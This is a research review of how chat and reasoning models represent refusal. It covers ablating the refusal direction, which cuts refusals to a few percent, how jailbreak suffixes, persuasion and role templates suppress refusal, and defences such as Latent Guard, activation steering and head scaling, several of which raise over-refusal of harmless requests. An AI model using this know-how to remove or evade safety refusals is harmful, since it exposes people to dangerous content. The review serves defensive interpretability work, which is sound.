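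The team traced the fall to the heads, the parallel units that make up the attention step. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally draw mainly on the text of the harmful request. With the suffix present, they drew on the suffix instead, so less of the request reached the place where refusal begins, and the heads contributed much less to the direction.

The explanation is neat, but it rests on only one suffix and one small model. The team had trouble finding suffixes that work across many requests and models, and they don't claim to have a complete account. Their result also differs from an earlier one by Zou and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that such suffixes barely change a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results can be right if the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately in its activations. In that case, a detector that measures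 the refusal direction would miss this attack, while one that measures harmfulness might still catch it.

### Reasoning models

Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not extend to larger, proprietary or future models. Reasoning models are an important test because they write out a chain of thought before they answer. In an ordinary chat model, the choice between refusing and complying has to happen by the first words of the response, but in a reasoning model it can happen anywhere in several paragraphs of text.

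Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, repeated the removal test on four open reasoning models from 2025, the largest being GPT-OSS-20B. They calculated two directions for each model by comparing requests it refused with requests it answered, using the tokens just after the prompt for one direction and the chain of thought for the other. Removing either direction reduced refusal in all four models. On 487 harmful and borderline requests, removing the chain-of-thought direction cut refusals from 93.4% to 3.5% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 60.0% to 7.5% in Qwen3-8B.

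The effect was weaker on the hardest cases, 24 requests that all four models consistently refused. The team graded answers to these from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. After the team removed the chain-of-thought direction, the average score was 0.89 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1, but only about 0.5 for Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. When the team instead removed the direction taken from the end of the prompt, the same DeepSeek model averaged 0.29.

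Removal also did more harm to these models than to the older ones. Their scores on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% in relative terms, so a score of 50% would drop to between 35% and 47.5%. After the end-of-prompt direction was removed, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish 40% of its attempts, up from 2.4%, in some cases because it got stuck in a loop or wrote gibberish. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a single direction separates refusal from general ability less cleanly in reasoning models than in the older ones.

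A model's refusal can depend partly on the reasoning it has already written, which it reads back as it continues. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it had always refused. The steered model complied with 39% of the requests when they kept the chain of thought from its original refusal, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when they let the model write a new one under steering. When they gave these new chains of thought to the unsteered model, it complied with 48% of the requests.

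Yang and colleagues argue that this makes reasoning models harder to manipulate through their activations alone. The 39% figure supports their claim, but it depends on freezing the old reasoning. Someone with white-box access doesn't need to freeze it and would then get 94%, about the same as steering achieves in ordinary chat models.

A direction from the end of the prompt worked poorly on this DeepSeek model in one study and very well in the other. The studies used different requests, edits and grading methods. Yang and colleagues counted whether the model complied at all, using an automatic judge that matched human labels for 86% of 50 sample answers. Both studies support the finding that the direction has a causal effect on refusal in newer models, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

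Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, add a smaller confirmation. They extracted the direction in Qwen3-8B and the older Llama-3.1-8B, and checked that removing it lowered refusal and adding it raised it. The format of a question also affected the direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions about hazardous topics, which the model mostly refused. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, it was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless text. A multiple-choice safety test can therefore measure what a model knows without triggering its refusal. The pattern in Qwen3-8B was much weaker and was based on few refused questions.

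### Other languages

The original experiment used English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated the requests into 13 other languages and tested several chat models from 2024. Removing a direction calculated from English requests greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in every language. Removing directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai also raised compliance, to around 90% or higher in the languages where the models normally refuse. The directions for different languages were nearly parallel.

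Yoruba was the exception, because the models already hardly refused in it. The unaltered Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 1.9% in English. One poorly protected language is little evidence about the others, so *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B, also a 2024 model. Directions from languages with good or partial safety training transferred broadly, but those from languages in which the model rarely refuses did not reliably change refusal in any language tested.

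These results suggest that a model uses one refusal mechanism for many languages, but that requests in some languages don't trigger it. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from three models and 18 languages. In some languages with little training data, a probe could still detect that a request was harmful, but the activation didn't extend far enough along the refusal direction to cause a refusal. For those languages, the problem is the connection between recognising harm and refusing, and the refusal mechanism itself may not need repair.

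### Why open weights make the difference

Removing the direction takes white-box access, which customers of a hosted model don't have. The company that runs the model also sets the system prompt, can screen requests and answers, and can replace the model if it finds a weakness. With a downloaded model, whoever has the copy makes all of those choices. With Llama-2, for example, the default system prompt blocked most attacks on the altered models, but anyone running them could leave it out.

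Arditi and colleagues still believe their method doesn't substantially change the risk of releasing weights. People already knew how to undo safety training by training a model further on harmful examples. The new method is simpler because it needs no harmful answers to learn from, but in their view it makes undoing safety training only slightly easier. Their argument is reasonable but not reassuring, because if safety training was already easy to undo, a released model's refusals never offered much protection against a determined user, and the risk depends mainly on what the model can do. The team considered that risk relatively low in 2024 but expected that it could soon become significant as models improved.

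Developers can still try to train models that keep refusing after someone removes the refusal direction. Without such training, a refusal rate measured before release applies only to the unmodified model.

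## How far refusal depends on more than one direction

Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction suppresses refusal in many chat models. They left open whether removing other directions would also work, and whether a model uses the same direction when it declines a request for reasons other than harm. Later studies have found more structure than one direction can describe, and some present this as a challenge to the original account. Most of their results are compatible with that account, because removing one direction can suppress a behaviour even if the behaviour has several causes. All the main studies, including those published in 2026, used chat models from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show whether newer models have the same structure.

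### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of by averaging activations. Their method adjusts a direction until removing it makes the model answer harmful requests but leaves its answers to harmless ones unchanged, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. They applied it to seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

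The optimised directions controlled refusal about as well as difference-in-means directions but did less damage. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the optimised direction gave an attack success rate of 76.8%, against 79.1% for the difference-in-means direction. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 61.1% to 56.7% with the optimised direction removed, and to 52.8% with the difference-in-means direction removed. Some of the TruthfulQA loss that Arditi and colleagues saw may therefore come from how they found their direction rather than from the loss of refusal.

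If two different directions can control refusal, there may be many more. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for a concept cone, a whole region of directions that each control the same behaviour. They describe it with $N$ perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ and include every direction of the form

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

where at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. With $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, the cone is the quarter of the plane in which neither coordinate is negative. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). Negative weights are ruled out because moving backwards along a refusal direction would work against refusal.

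The team drew 256 directions at random from each cone and measured the attack success rate after removing each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but the weakest directions in a cone worked less well as its dimensions increased. In the Qwen2.5 family, they worsened faster in smaller models. This may be because smaller models have less room for separate directions in the residual stream, which has 1,536 dimensions in the 1.5B model and 5,120 in the 14B model.

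A cone does not by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a model computes a refusal score along the single direction (0.71, 0.71) and refuses when the score is above 1.5. A harmful request with activation (1.4, 1.4) scores about 2, so the model refuses it. Removing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 1.4), which scores about 1, so the model no longer refuses. Removing (0, 1) has the same effect, so two perpendicular directions each control refusal even though the model uses only one to compute the score. This explanation is less plausible for five dimensions, because removing one of five directions spaced evenly around the true one would lower the score by only a fifth.

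### When two directions are independent

Perpendicular directions look as though they should be independent. If $r$ and $v$ are at right angles, removing $v$ from an activation leaves its score along $r$ unchanged:

$$r^\top (x - v v^\top x) = r^\top x$$

This is true at the layer where the edit happens, but later layers compute their output from the edited activation and can change the score along $r$. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this with a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. They removed one of the two directions and tracked the other across the layers on 128 harmful requests. Whichever direction they removed, the activations became less aligned with the other one in later layers.

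They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ pass if removing $\mu$ doesn't change how closely the activations align with $\lambda$ at any layer considered:

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda)$$

The same must hold with the two directions swapped. In practice, the optimiser penalised changes in alignment over the first 90% of layers, so the directions it found are only approximately independent.

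The search found several independent directions in each model. Each new direction controlled refusal less well than the last, but all did clearly better than random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose as more of them were removed together, and removing four or more raised it further than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce this gain. This is the best evidence in the study that the independent directions contribute separately to refusal.

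Altering only the input, without editing the model's internals, could greatly weaken the first independent direction. The altered inputs got past refusal in 36% of attempts, about as often as removing that direction did.

These experiments test independence only in a narrow sense, so two directions can pass the test and still contribute to the same later decision to refuse. The results suggest that something like this happens, because removing any one of the directions weakens refusal, as one would expect if their contributions add up. If the directions were backups for one another, removing one would leave refusal intact. Wollschläger and colleagues also point out that they optimised every direction towards the same example answers, which may have kept them from finding mechanisms that differ more.

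### Eleven kinds of refusal

A chat model also declines harmless requests, for example when it lacks the information or tools it needs, or when a user asks about its childhood. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Four cover incomplete requests, unanswerable questions, unsupported tasks and questions that treat the model as a person, and the last is over-refusal.

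The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each kind of refusal from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two kinds was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but it ranged from −0.06 between incomplete requests and over-refusal to 0.92 between hate speech and help with crimes. Chance variation in the prompts can't explain these differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind had an average similarity of at least 0.97. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and one for requests the model can't properly answer.

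Different directions could still have the same effect on behaviour. The researchers tested this by adding each direction in turn while the model handled 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. This similarity means little, because the model was refusing almost everything. A tenth of that strength gives a fairer comparison, and the directions still had similar effects, with Gemma refusing 89% to 97% of the harmful prompts and 20% to 29% of the harmless ones.

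At three-tenths of full strength, over-refusal ranged from 38% to 82% across directions. But a direction with a weaker effect can reach a similar balance of refusal and over-refusal at a higher strength. For example, the direction for help with crimes gave 98% refusal and 66% over-refusal at three-tenths strength, while the direction for unanswerable questions gave 98% and 71% at six-tenths. The paper describes this shared trade-off as a single control knob.

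The directions differed more in how they made a model refuse. When the researchers asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for incomplete requests replied that it didn't understand, and one steared along the direction for questions about the model replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal. This was clearest in Gemma, where the direction for questions about the model produced refusals about the model's own limits for all 25 test prompts. In Llama and Qwen, the same direction most often led to refusals about safety.

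### Removing the safety direction

Removing a direction separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. After the researchers removed a safety direction from Gemma, it still refused 0% to 15% of the safety requests it had previously refused, but 34% to 45% of the four kinds of request it couldn't properly answer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* gives the remaining refusal on these four kinds as roughly 30% to 50% across the three models, but its detailed results show only 11% for incomplete requests in Llama and 15% in Qwen. Llama also still refused 43% of one set of safety requests. The Llama and Qwen figures are harder to interpret because the researchers selected the test prompts based on what Gemma refused.

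Some of the remaining refusals may not need a refusal mechanism. A text-only model asked to transcribe a recording, for example, has nothing to transcribe and would have to invent an answer to comply.

The effect of removing a direction also depended heavily on the prompts used to find it. In Gemma, removing any one of the 11 directions stopped at most 14% of refusals across all kinds. Two of the directions tested came from different selections of 32 harmful prompts from the same safety benchmark, WildGuardMix. Removing one stopped 1.8% of refusals, and removing the other stopped 75.8%. Removing directions found from a mix of a few prompts of every kind stopped an average of 35% to 46% of refusals, depending on the model. The main text gives 69.5% to 87.1% for such a mix, but the appendix lists those figures under other ways of choosing the prompts. A direction whose removal fails to stop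 refusals may therefore be a poor estimate, so the failure isn't good evidence of a separate mechanism.

The researchers used SAEs to explain why such different directions have similar effects. For each kind of refusal in Gemma, they ranked the features that were active more often on refused prompts than on answered ones. Any two kinds shared between 73% and 98% of their top 1,000 features at a given layer. The researchers infer that refusal has a shared core of features, plus others that are specific to a subject or style. They also report that nearly 900 features appear in all 11 lists, but this can't be right, because some pairs of lists share fewer than 800.

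The shared core is plausible but less certain than those percentages suggest. Only about 1,200 features appeared in any of the lists, so lists of 1,000 were bound to overlap heavily. Steering with just ten features for each kind gives better evidence. It again raised refusal and over-refusal together, while random features had a much weaker effect.

### Refusing because of an instruction

A model can refuse because of its safety training or because someone has told it to. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared how many directions it takes to control each kind of refusal, counting an edit as successful only if the model's answers stayed coherent. They define a behaviour as having a steering dimensionality of three if control improves with up to three directions and then levels off.

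In Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, one direction was enough for safety refusal. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. Using two, three or five directions brought little improvement. Different mathematical methods also produced different directions that worked about equally well, as would be expected from the cone results.

Removing all five directions was not enough to restore normal answers when the models had been told to refuse everything, even a question about nuclear fission and fusion. It had little effect in Llama, and in Qwen it changed refusal but made the answers incoherent. The safety direction barely reduced this kind of refusal in either model.

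This helps explain why, in the original removal experiment, Llama-2 models without their refusal direction still rejected most harmful requests if they had their default system prompt. Wang and colleagues show that written instructions can make a model refuse without the safety direction. But telling the models to refuse only harmful requests did not protect them from removal, and Llama-2's default prompt is closer to that instruction than to a ban on all answers.

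The contrast between one direction and five also partly reflects the method. Wang and colleagues built the safety directions by comparing harmful and harmless requests before the model answered. They built the general ones by comparing completed refusals with completed answers to the same harmless question. By the end of a refusal, the activations may represent the text already written more than the decision to refuse. They also removed directions only in the middle third of the layers, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed them at every layer. A different set of five directions might succeed where these failed.

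### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Both of those studies compare refusals that have different causes. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits a single refusal into two parts, recognising that a request is harmful and deciding to decline it. A difference-in-means direction built from harmful and harmless requests mixes these two parts.

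Zhao and colleagues used the cases where the model gets it wrong. They studied Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and for each model they collected harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused, such as a question about how to "kill the lights". They then checked whether the activations for these requests were closer to the average for refused harmful requests or to the average for answered harmless ones:

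$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

A positive score means that the activation $h$ is closer to the harmful average.

At the last token of the user's request, the scores reflected whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, the scores instead reflected whether the model refused. In Llama-2, the directions from the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

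Adding either direction can cause refusal, so refusals alone can't show that the two have different effects. The team followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". On harmless requests, where the right answer is "No", adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the request were harmful. Adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

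This is good evidence that the directions have different effects, although the comparison isn't entirely even. The team added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. They added the refusal direction to all tokens, because otherwise it had almost no effect. They also had to reword the question for some models.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a result that fits the account less well. It compared harmless requests that Gemma-2 9B refused with harmless requests that it answered, at tokens near the end of the template. The resulting direction was almost perpendicular to the one for refused harmful requests, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.10. If those tokens represented only the decision to refuse, the two directions should be close. The models and exact tokens differ between the studies, but harmfulness probably still has some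 influence at the end of the template.

Harmfulness isn't a single direction either. Zhao and colleagues found that in Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those for other categories of harm, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. Subtracting the harmfulness direction for hate and violence made the model judge every test request in that category harmless, while subtracting the one for political campaigning did so for only 32% of those requests.

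### What different jailbreaks change

This separation can explain why adversarial suffixes suppressed refusal in one early study but left the model's representation of harmfulness almost unchanged in another. Other researchers observed that, at the end of the template, the model's internal representations of successful jailbreaks resemble those of harmless requests, and some concluded that the jailbreaks had led the model to classify them as harmless.

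But a jailbreak may look like a harmless request at that point only because the model is about to answer both. Zhao and colleagues measured the harmfulness and refusal scores for three types of successful jailbreak. For two of them, adversarial suffixes and templates that wrap a request in a fictional role, the refusal score generally became negative. In some of these cases the harmfulness score stayed high, so the model was answering a request that it still represented as harmful.

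Persuasive rewordings sometimes made the harmfulness score negative as well, so the model seemed to represent the request as harmless. The cause of a successful jailbreak can therefore vary with the method, and even between prompts of the same type. An explanation based on one suffix, such as the suffix Arditi and colleagues studied in Qwen 1.8B, may not apply to a persuasive prompt.

### Latent Guard

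If a model often represents a request as harmful but answers it anyway, a detector can use that representation. Zhao and colleagues built one called Latent Guard. It computes the harmfulness score at the last token of the request, averages it over all layers, and flags the request if the result is positive. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to set the average for each class, and it uses activations that the model already computes.

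The team compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a newer version of the classifier that Arditi and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage of prompts each classified correctly, with Latent Guard first.

| Prompts | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with adversarial suffix | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Harmful, persuasive rewording | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
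| Harmful, jailbreak template | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmful, answered without a jailbreak | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless, but refused by the model | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, worse in three and equally well in one. Its largest advantage was on persuasive prompts, but it still missed between 25% and 58% of them. Such misses are to be expected if persuasion can lower the harmfulness score itself.

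The test conditions favoured Latent Guard, because many of its examples came from the same benchmarks as the test prompts. It did much worse on ToxicChat, a separate set of real user messages. There, the Qwen2 version caught 34.0% of unsafe messages and wrongly flagged 19.9% of safe ones, while Llama Guard 3 caught 47.2% and wrongly flagged 7.4%. The Llama-2 version caught 72.7% of unsafe messages but wrongly flagged 64.7% of safe ones.

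On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught between 20% and 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a few examples from the dataset, such as 50, raised this to between 83% and 95%. Those figures cover only harmful texts, so they don't show whether false positives rose too. The need for examples from the dataset makes sense if different kinds of harm have different directions.

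Latent Guard's signal also survived an attack that weakens refusal. Zhao and colleagues trained the models further on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed. This would be useful to a company that lets customers train its models but runs the detector itself. The detector offers no protection once someone has downloaded the weights, since they can leave it out. The team did not test attacks designed to lower the harmfulness score.

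### A simple control without a simple mechanism

Arditi and colleagues found evidence that a refusal direction gives simple control over safety refusal, and Wang and colleagues found the same control in two more models. The mechanism behind refusal may still be complex, just as one main switch can turn off every light in a house with many separate circuits. Removing the direction shows that the signals needed for refusal can be disrupted together, but it doesn't show how many there are or what produces them.

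Removal experiments can also miss parts of the mechanism that are normally inactive. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites a 2026 study in which Prakash and colleagues found "hydra" features, refusal features that stay dormant until someone suppresses earlier ones. Comparing average activations on ordinary prompts therefore wouldn't find them. If they become active during an edit, they may also hide how much the suppressed features normally contribute.

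Whether refusal depends on one direction or several matters more to a defender than to an attacker. An attacker with white-box access needs only one direction that works, but a developer who protects only the difference-in-means direction may leave other directions in the cone exposed. Similarly, a persuasive prompt that lowers both the refusal score and the harmfulness score would escape a detector that uses either score.

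## Steering a language model away from harmful answers while it runs

A detector can block a jailbreak from outside the model. Run-time correction instead edits the activations so that the model produces the refusal itself.

The developer first chooses a layer to edit and a direction, or a set of SAE features, that affects refusal. They then decide which prompts and tokens the edit applies to, and how strong it should be. When a prompt arrives, the software runs the model up to the chosen layer, changes the activation there and passes the result to the later layers. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and the software either repeats the edit for each new token or stops after the first.

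### Why a fixed push raises over-refusal

The simplest method adds the same vector to every prompt. Suppose a model refuses when a prompt scores above 2 along the refusal direction. A harmful request scores 2.6 on its own but 1.4 inside a jailbreak, while a harmless question about how to kill a computer process scores 1.5. Adding a vector that raises every score by 0.7 brings the jailbreak to 2.1 and the harmless question to 2.2, so the model refuses both.

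Along this one direction, adding 0.7 to every prompt's score has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.3. Adding more blocks more jailbreaks and more harmless questions, but never changes the order of their scores. This helps explain why all 11 refusal directions in Gemma raised refusal and over-refusal together. In a real model, later layers can respond to the edit in more complicated ways, so developers have to measure the trade-off.

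### Jailbreak Antidote

In *Jailbreak Antidote*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a fixed push on nine chat models, now dated, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded activations at the last token of harmful and harmless prompts, and took the direction along which all these activations varied most. This calculation ignores which prompts are harmful, so it finds a safety direction only if harmfulness is the largest source of variation.

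They then kept the 5% of the direction's components with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. At selected layers, the software adds the result to the last token's activation:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \, (d \odot m)$$

Here $d$ is the direction, $m$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the components to keep, $\odot$ multiplies matching components, and $\alpha$ is the strength. In Llama-3 8B, this changes about 205 of the 4,096 numbers at each selected layer.

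Shen and colleagues conclude that models store safety information in a small share of components. At the same strength, editing every component damaged ordinary answers much more than editing 5% of components. But the vector that edits every component is longer, so the same strength makes a larger change. Across a range of strengths, the two versions had nearly the same trade-off between safety and usefulness. The other 95% of components therefore seem to add little, but the experiment doesn't show that editing them is harmful in itself.

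The main test combined 100 harmful requests with ten existing kinds of jailbreak. Steering raised the share of attacks that failed from 68.9% to 99.4% in Llama-3 8B and from 61.4% to 100% in Llama-3 70B. It helped less in Llama-3.1 8B (63.1% to 78.0%) and Gemma-2 9B (54.5% to 78.1%). These figures may overstate the defence's effectiveness, because the judge counted an attack as successful only if it rated the answer 10 out of 10 for harmfulness.

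At the chosen strengths, steering had little effect on the quality of answers to ordinary requests. When an automatic judge compared steered and original models' answers, steered Llama-3.1 8B won 51.9% of comparisons and steered Gemma-2 9B won 47.4%, where 50% would mean no difference. A defence that combines answers to several rewordings of each prompt stopped more attacks on both models, but its win rates were only 26.6% for Llama and 33.9% for Gemma. Calculating the steering direction took under a minute for Llama-3 8B and just over five minutes for Llama-3 70B, and steering barely changed response time.

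Stronger steering made the models refuse more harmless requests. In one example, a model steered at strength 0.28 refused a reworded request about racist letters but still wrote a letter congratulating a colleague on an interracial marriage. At strength 0.51, it refused both requests.

### CC-Delta

Because features overlap, steering can have side effects. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, tried to reduce these effects by using an SAE to choose what to steer. Their method, CC-Delta, compares a harmful request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak. It compares features only at the request's tokens, which are identical in both prompts, so any differences come from the surrounding text.

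The method averages each feature over those tokens and subtracts the jailbreak value from the original value. It discards features that differ in more than 95% of the pairs, because these probably reflect the jailbreaks' shared formatting. It then uses a statistical test to keep features that shift consistently in one direction, and ranks them by the size of their typical shift relative to the spread of their shifts. Assogba and colleagues used 2,020 pairs from five kinds of jailbreak.

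Steering adds the average shift back to the top-ranked features. If a feature averages 12 for the plain requests and 3 inside jailbreaks, steering at strength 1 adds 9 to it. Effective steering often needed tens or hundreds of features. In Llama-3.1 8B, the top 25 features were all weaker inside jailbreaks, and only six were active there. This suggests the jailbreaks work partly by suppressing features that the plain request would activate. The features are hard to interpret, though. For example, the automatic label of the fourth-ranked one refers to health-conscious drinks.

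Running the SAE made the steering step 13 to 29 times slower, but the software can avoid this by combining the effects of the chosen features in advance into a single vector to add to each token. CC-Delta therefore still steers with a fixed vector, and the SAE only helps to choose its direction.

The team tested four models from 2024 on 12 kinds of jailbreak, and tested a thirteenth separately. Their safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers, rated from 0 to 100. They also measured knowledge, fluency and instruction-following. The table shows the safest settings they found that lowered none of these three measures by more than 10 points. "Ordinary steering" adds an average difference in activations without an SAE, and "reminder" is a written instruction to behave responsibly.

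| Model | Original safety | CC-Delta | Ordinary steering | Reminder | Instruction-following under CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 | −9.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 | −9.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 | −6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 | −7.4 |

CC-Delta beat ordinary steering in every model, though barely in Gemma 2 9B. It also did better on kinds of jailbreak the team had left out when choosing features. But the gains are modest given that it lowered instruction-following scores by 7 to 9 points. The reminder lowered those scores by at most half a point and did better than CC-Delta in Llama-3.1 8B. Many jailbreaks work by giving the model instructions, such as to play a role, so steering that weakens their influence may also weaken the influence of ordinary instructions.

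OpenAI's moderation service, a separate filter applied to the prompts, did better still at this level of damage, raising the safety scores to between 78.9 and 84.3. That comparison favours the filter, because it doesn't count harmless prompts that the filter would block. CC-Delta could reach higher scores with stronger steering, but this did more damage. With no limit on the damage, its safety scores were about 99, on a measure that counts gibberish as safe, while fluency fell from about 100 to between 0 and 20.

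Over-refusal was a smaller problem. On a benchmark of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, the steered models' willingness to answer fell more slowly than their ability to follow instructions.

### ASGuard

A developer who knows about one weakness can try to correct only the parts of the model involved in it. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, studied a jailbreak that rewords harmful requests in the past tense. They compared cases where it worked with cases where it failed, and identified attention heads that seemed to matter only when it worked. Switching off those heads in Llama-3.1 8B cut the attack success rate from 42% to 29%. Across four models, the rate fell by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 points from switching off random heads.

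Switching a head off also removes anything useful it does, so Park and colleagues trained a multiplier for each number in the head's output. If a head produces (2, 1) and its multipliers are 0.3 and 1.1, the output becomes (0.6, 1.1). Training adjusted the multipliers to make the model more likely to refuse the reworded requests, and left the model's weights unchanged.

The full ASGuard method then trains the whole model to refuse while the multipliers are in place, and removes the multipliers afterwards. Only the scaling step corrects the model while it runs. Each cell in the table gives the percentages for the original model, scaling alone and the full method, in that order. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests, chosen to be difficult, that the model refuses. MMLU tests general knowledge.

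| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 42 / 13 / 8 | 28.9 / 66.2 / 66.8 | 68.2 / 64.3 / 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51 / 37 / 8 | 12.9 / 42.6 / 70.5 | 74.2 / 73.1 / 74.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 38 / 26 / 19 | 70.5 / 72.4 / 88.0 | 72.2 / 50.3 / 72.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 28 / 17 / 9 | 43.5 / 48.8 / 69.2 | 60.5 / 59.5 / 60.6 |

Scaling only a few heads still cut Gemma's MMLU score by almost a third and more than doubled over-refusal in Llama and Qwen. The extra training restored the lost knowledge but left over-refusal as high or raised it further. Park and colleagues still call the balance between safety and usefulness good, partly because their combined score also rises when a model refuses more of the toxic requests. They acknowledge that the method depends on tracing a weakness to particular heads, which may not be possible for more complex attacks.

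### Steering only when a score calls for it

Conditional steering computes a score from an activation and edits the activation only if the score meets a condition. In the earlier example, the software could skip the edit for the question about killing a process if a second score, such as one for harmfulness, was low. JBShield, for instance, edits activations after its detector flags a prompt as a jailbreak.

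*The Assistant Axis* (January 2026) applies a similar idea to a model's persona. It compares a model's activations as the model plays many different characters, and finds a direction along which an activation's score tracks how close the model is to its default role as an assistant. Conversations about the model's own nature, or with emotionally vulnerable users, can cause it to drift from that role and behave strangely or harmfully. Activation capping keeps the score within its normal range. If the lower limit is 1, capping raises a score of 0.3 to 1 and leaves a score of 1.4 unchanged. This made the models more stable in such conversations and more resistant to jailbreaks that assign them a persona. But capping does nothing about a harmful request that leaves the score within the normal range.

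Any conditional method depends on a score that means the same thing for every kind of input. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) found that the score loses this consistency when a model also accepts images. They calculated refusal directions from text alone, then used them to score images. Safe and unsafe images both scored high in Gemma 3 4B, and the direction also separated them poorly in two other models. When they amplified the score at one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4% of safe images.

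The cause seems to be a component that all images share, which happens to point towards refusal. The team estimated it by averaging the activations for randomly coloured images, which have no meaningful content, and subtracted this average from each new activation. Suppose a safe image scores 1.5 along the refusal direction, an unsafe one scores 2.5 and the coloured images average 2. After the subtraction, the safe image scores −0.5 and the unsafe one 0.5, so a threshold of zero separates them.

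Their method, MARS, steers towards refusal only if the centred score is positive. The size of the push is the activation's distance from the nearer of two average activations, one for text prompts the model refused and one for those it answered. This is meant to keep the edited activation close to those the model normally produces. The size doesn't depend on how high the score is, so an image that scores just above zero can still get a large push. During the answer, MARS edits activations only at the first generated token.

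D'Incà and colleagues tested five models from 2025 and 2026 by asking them to caption safe and unsafe images. In Qwen3-VL 8B, refusal rose from 14.2% to 78.5% for unsafe images and from 0.1% to 2.2% for safe ones. In Molmo2 8B, it rose from 0.2% to 68.1% for unsafe images and from 0.1% to 7.3% for safe ones. Without centring, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images.

The condition contributed less than centring did. Without it, the three models tested refused almost exactly the same share of safe images, and their scores on a set of difficult questions about images fell by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points. This makes sense because, without the condition, MARS pushes images with negative scores away from refusal.

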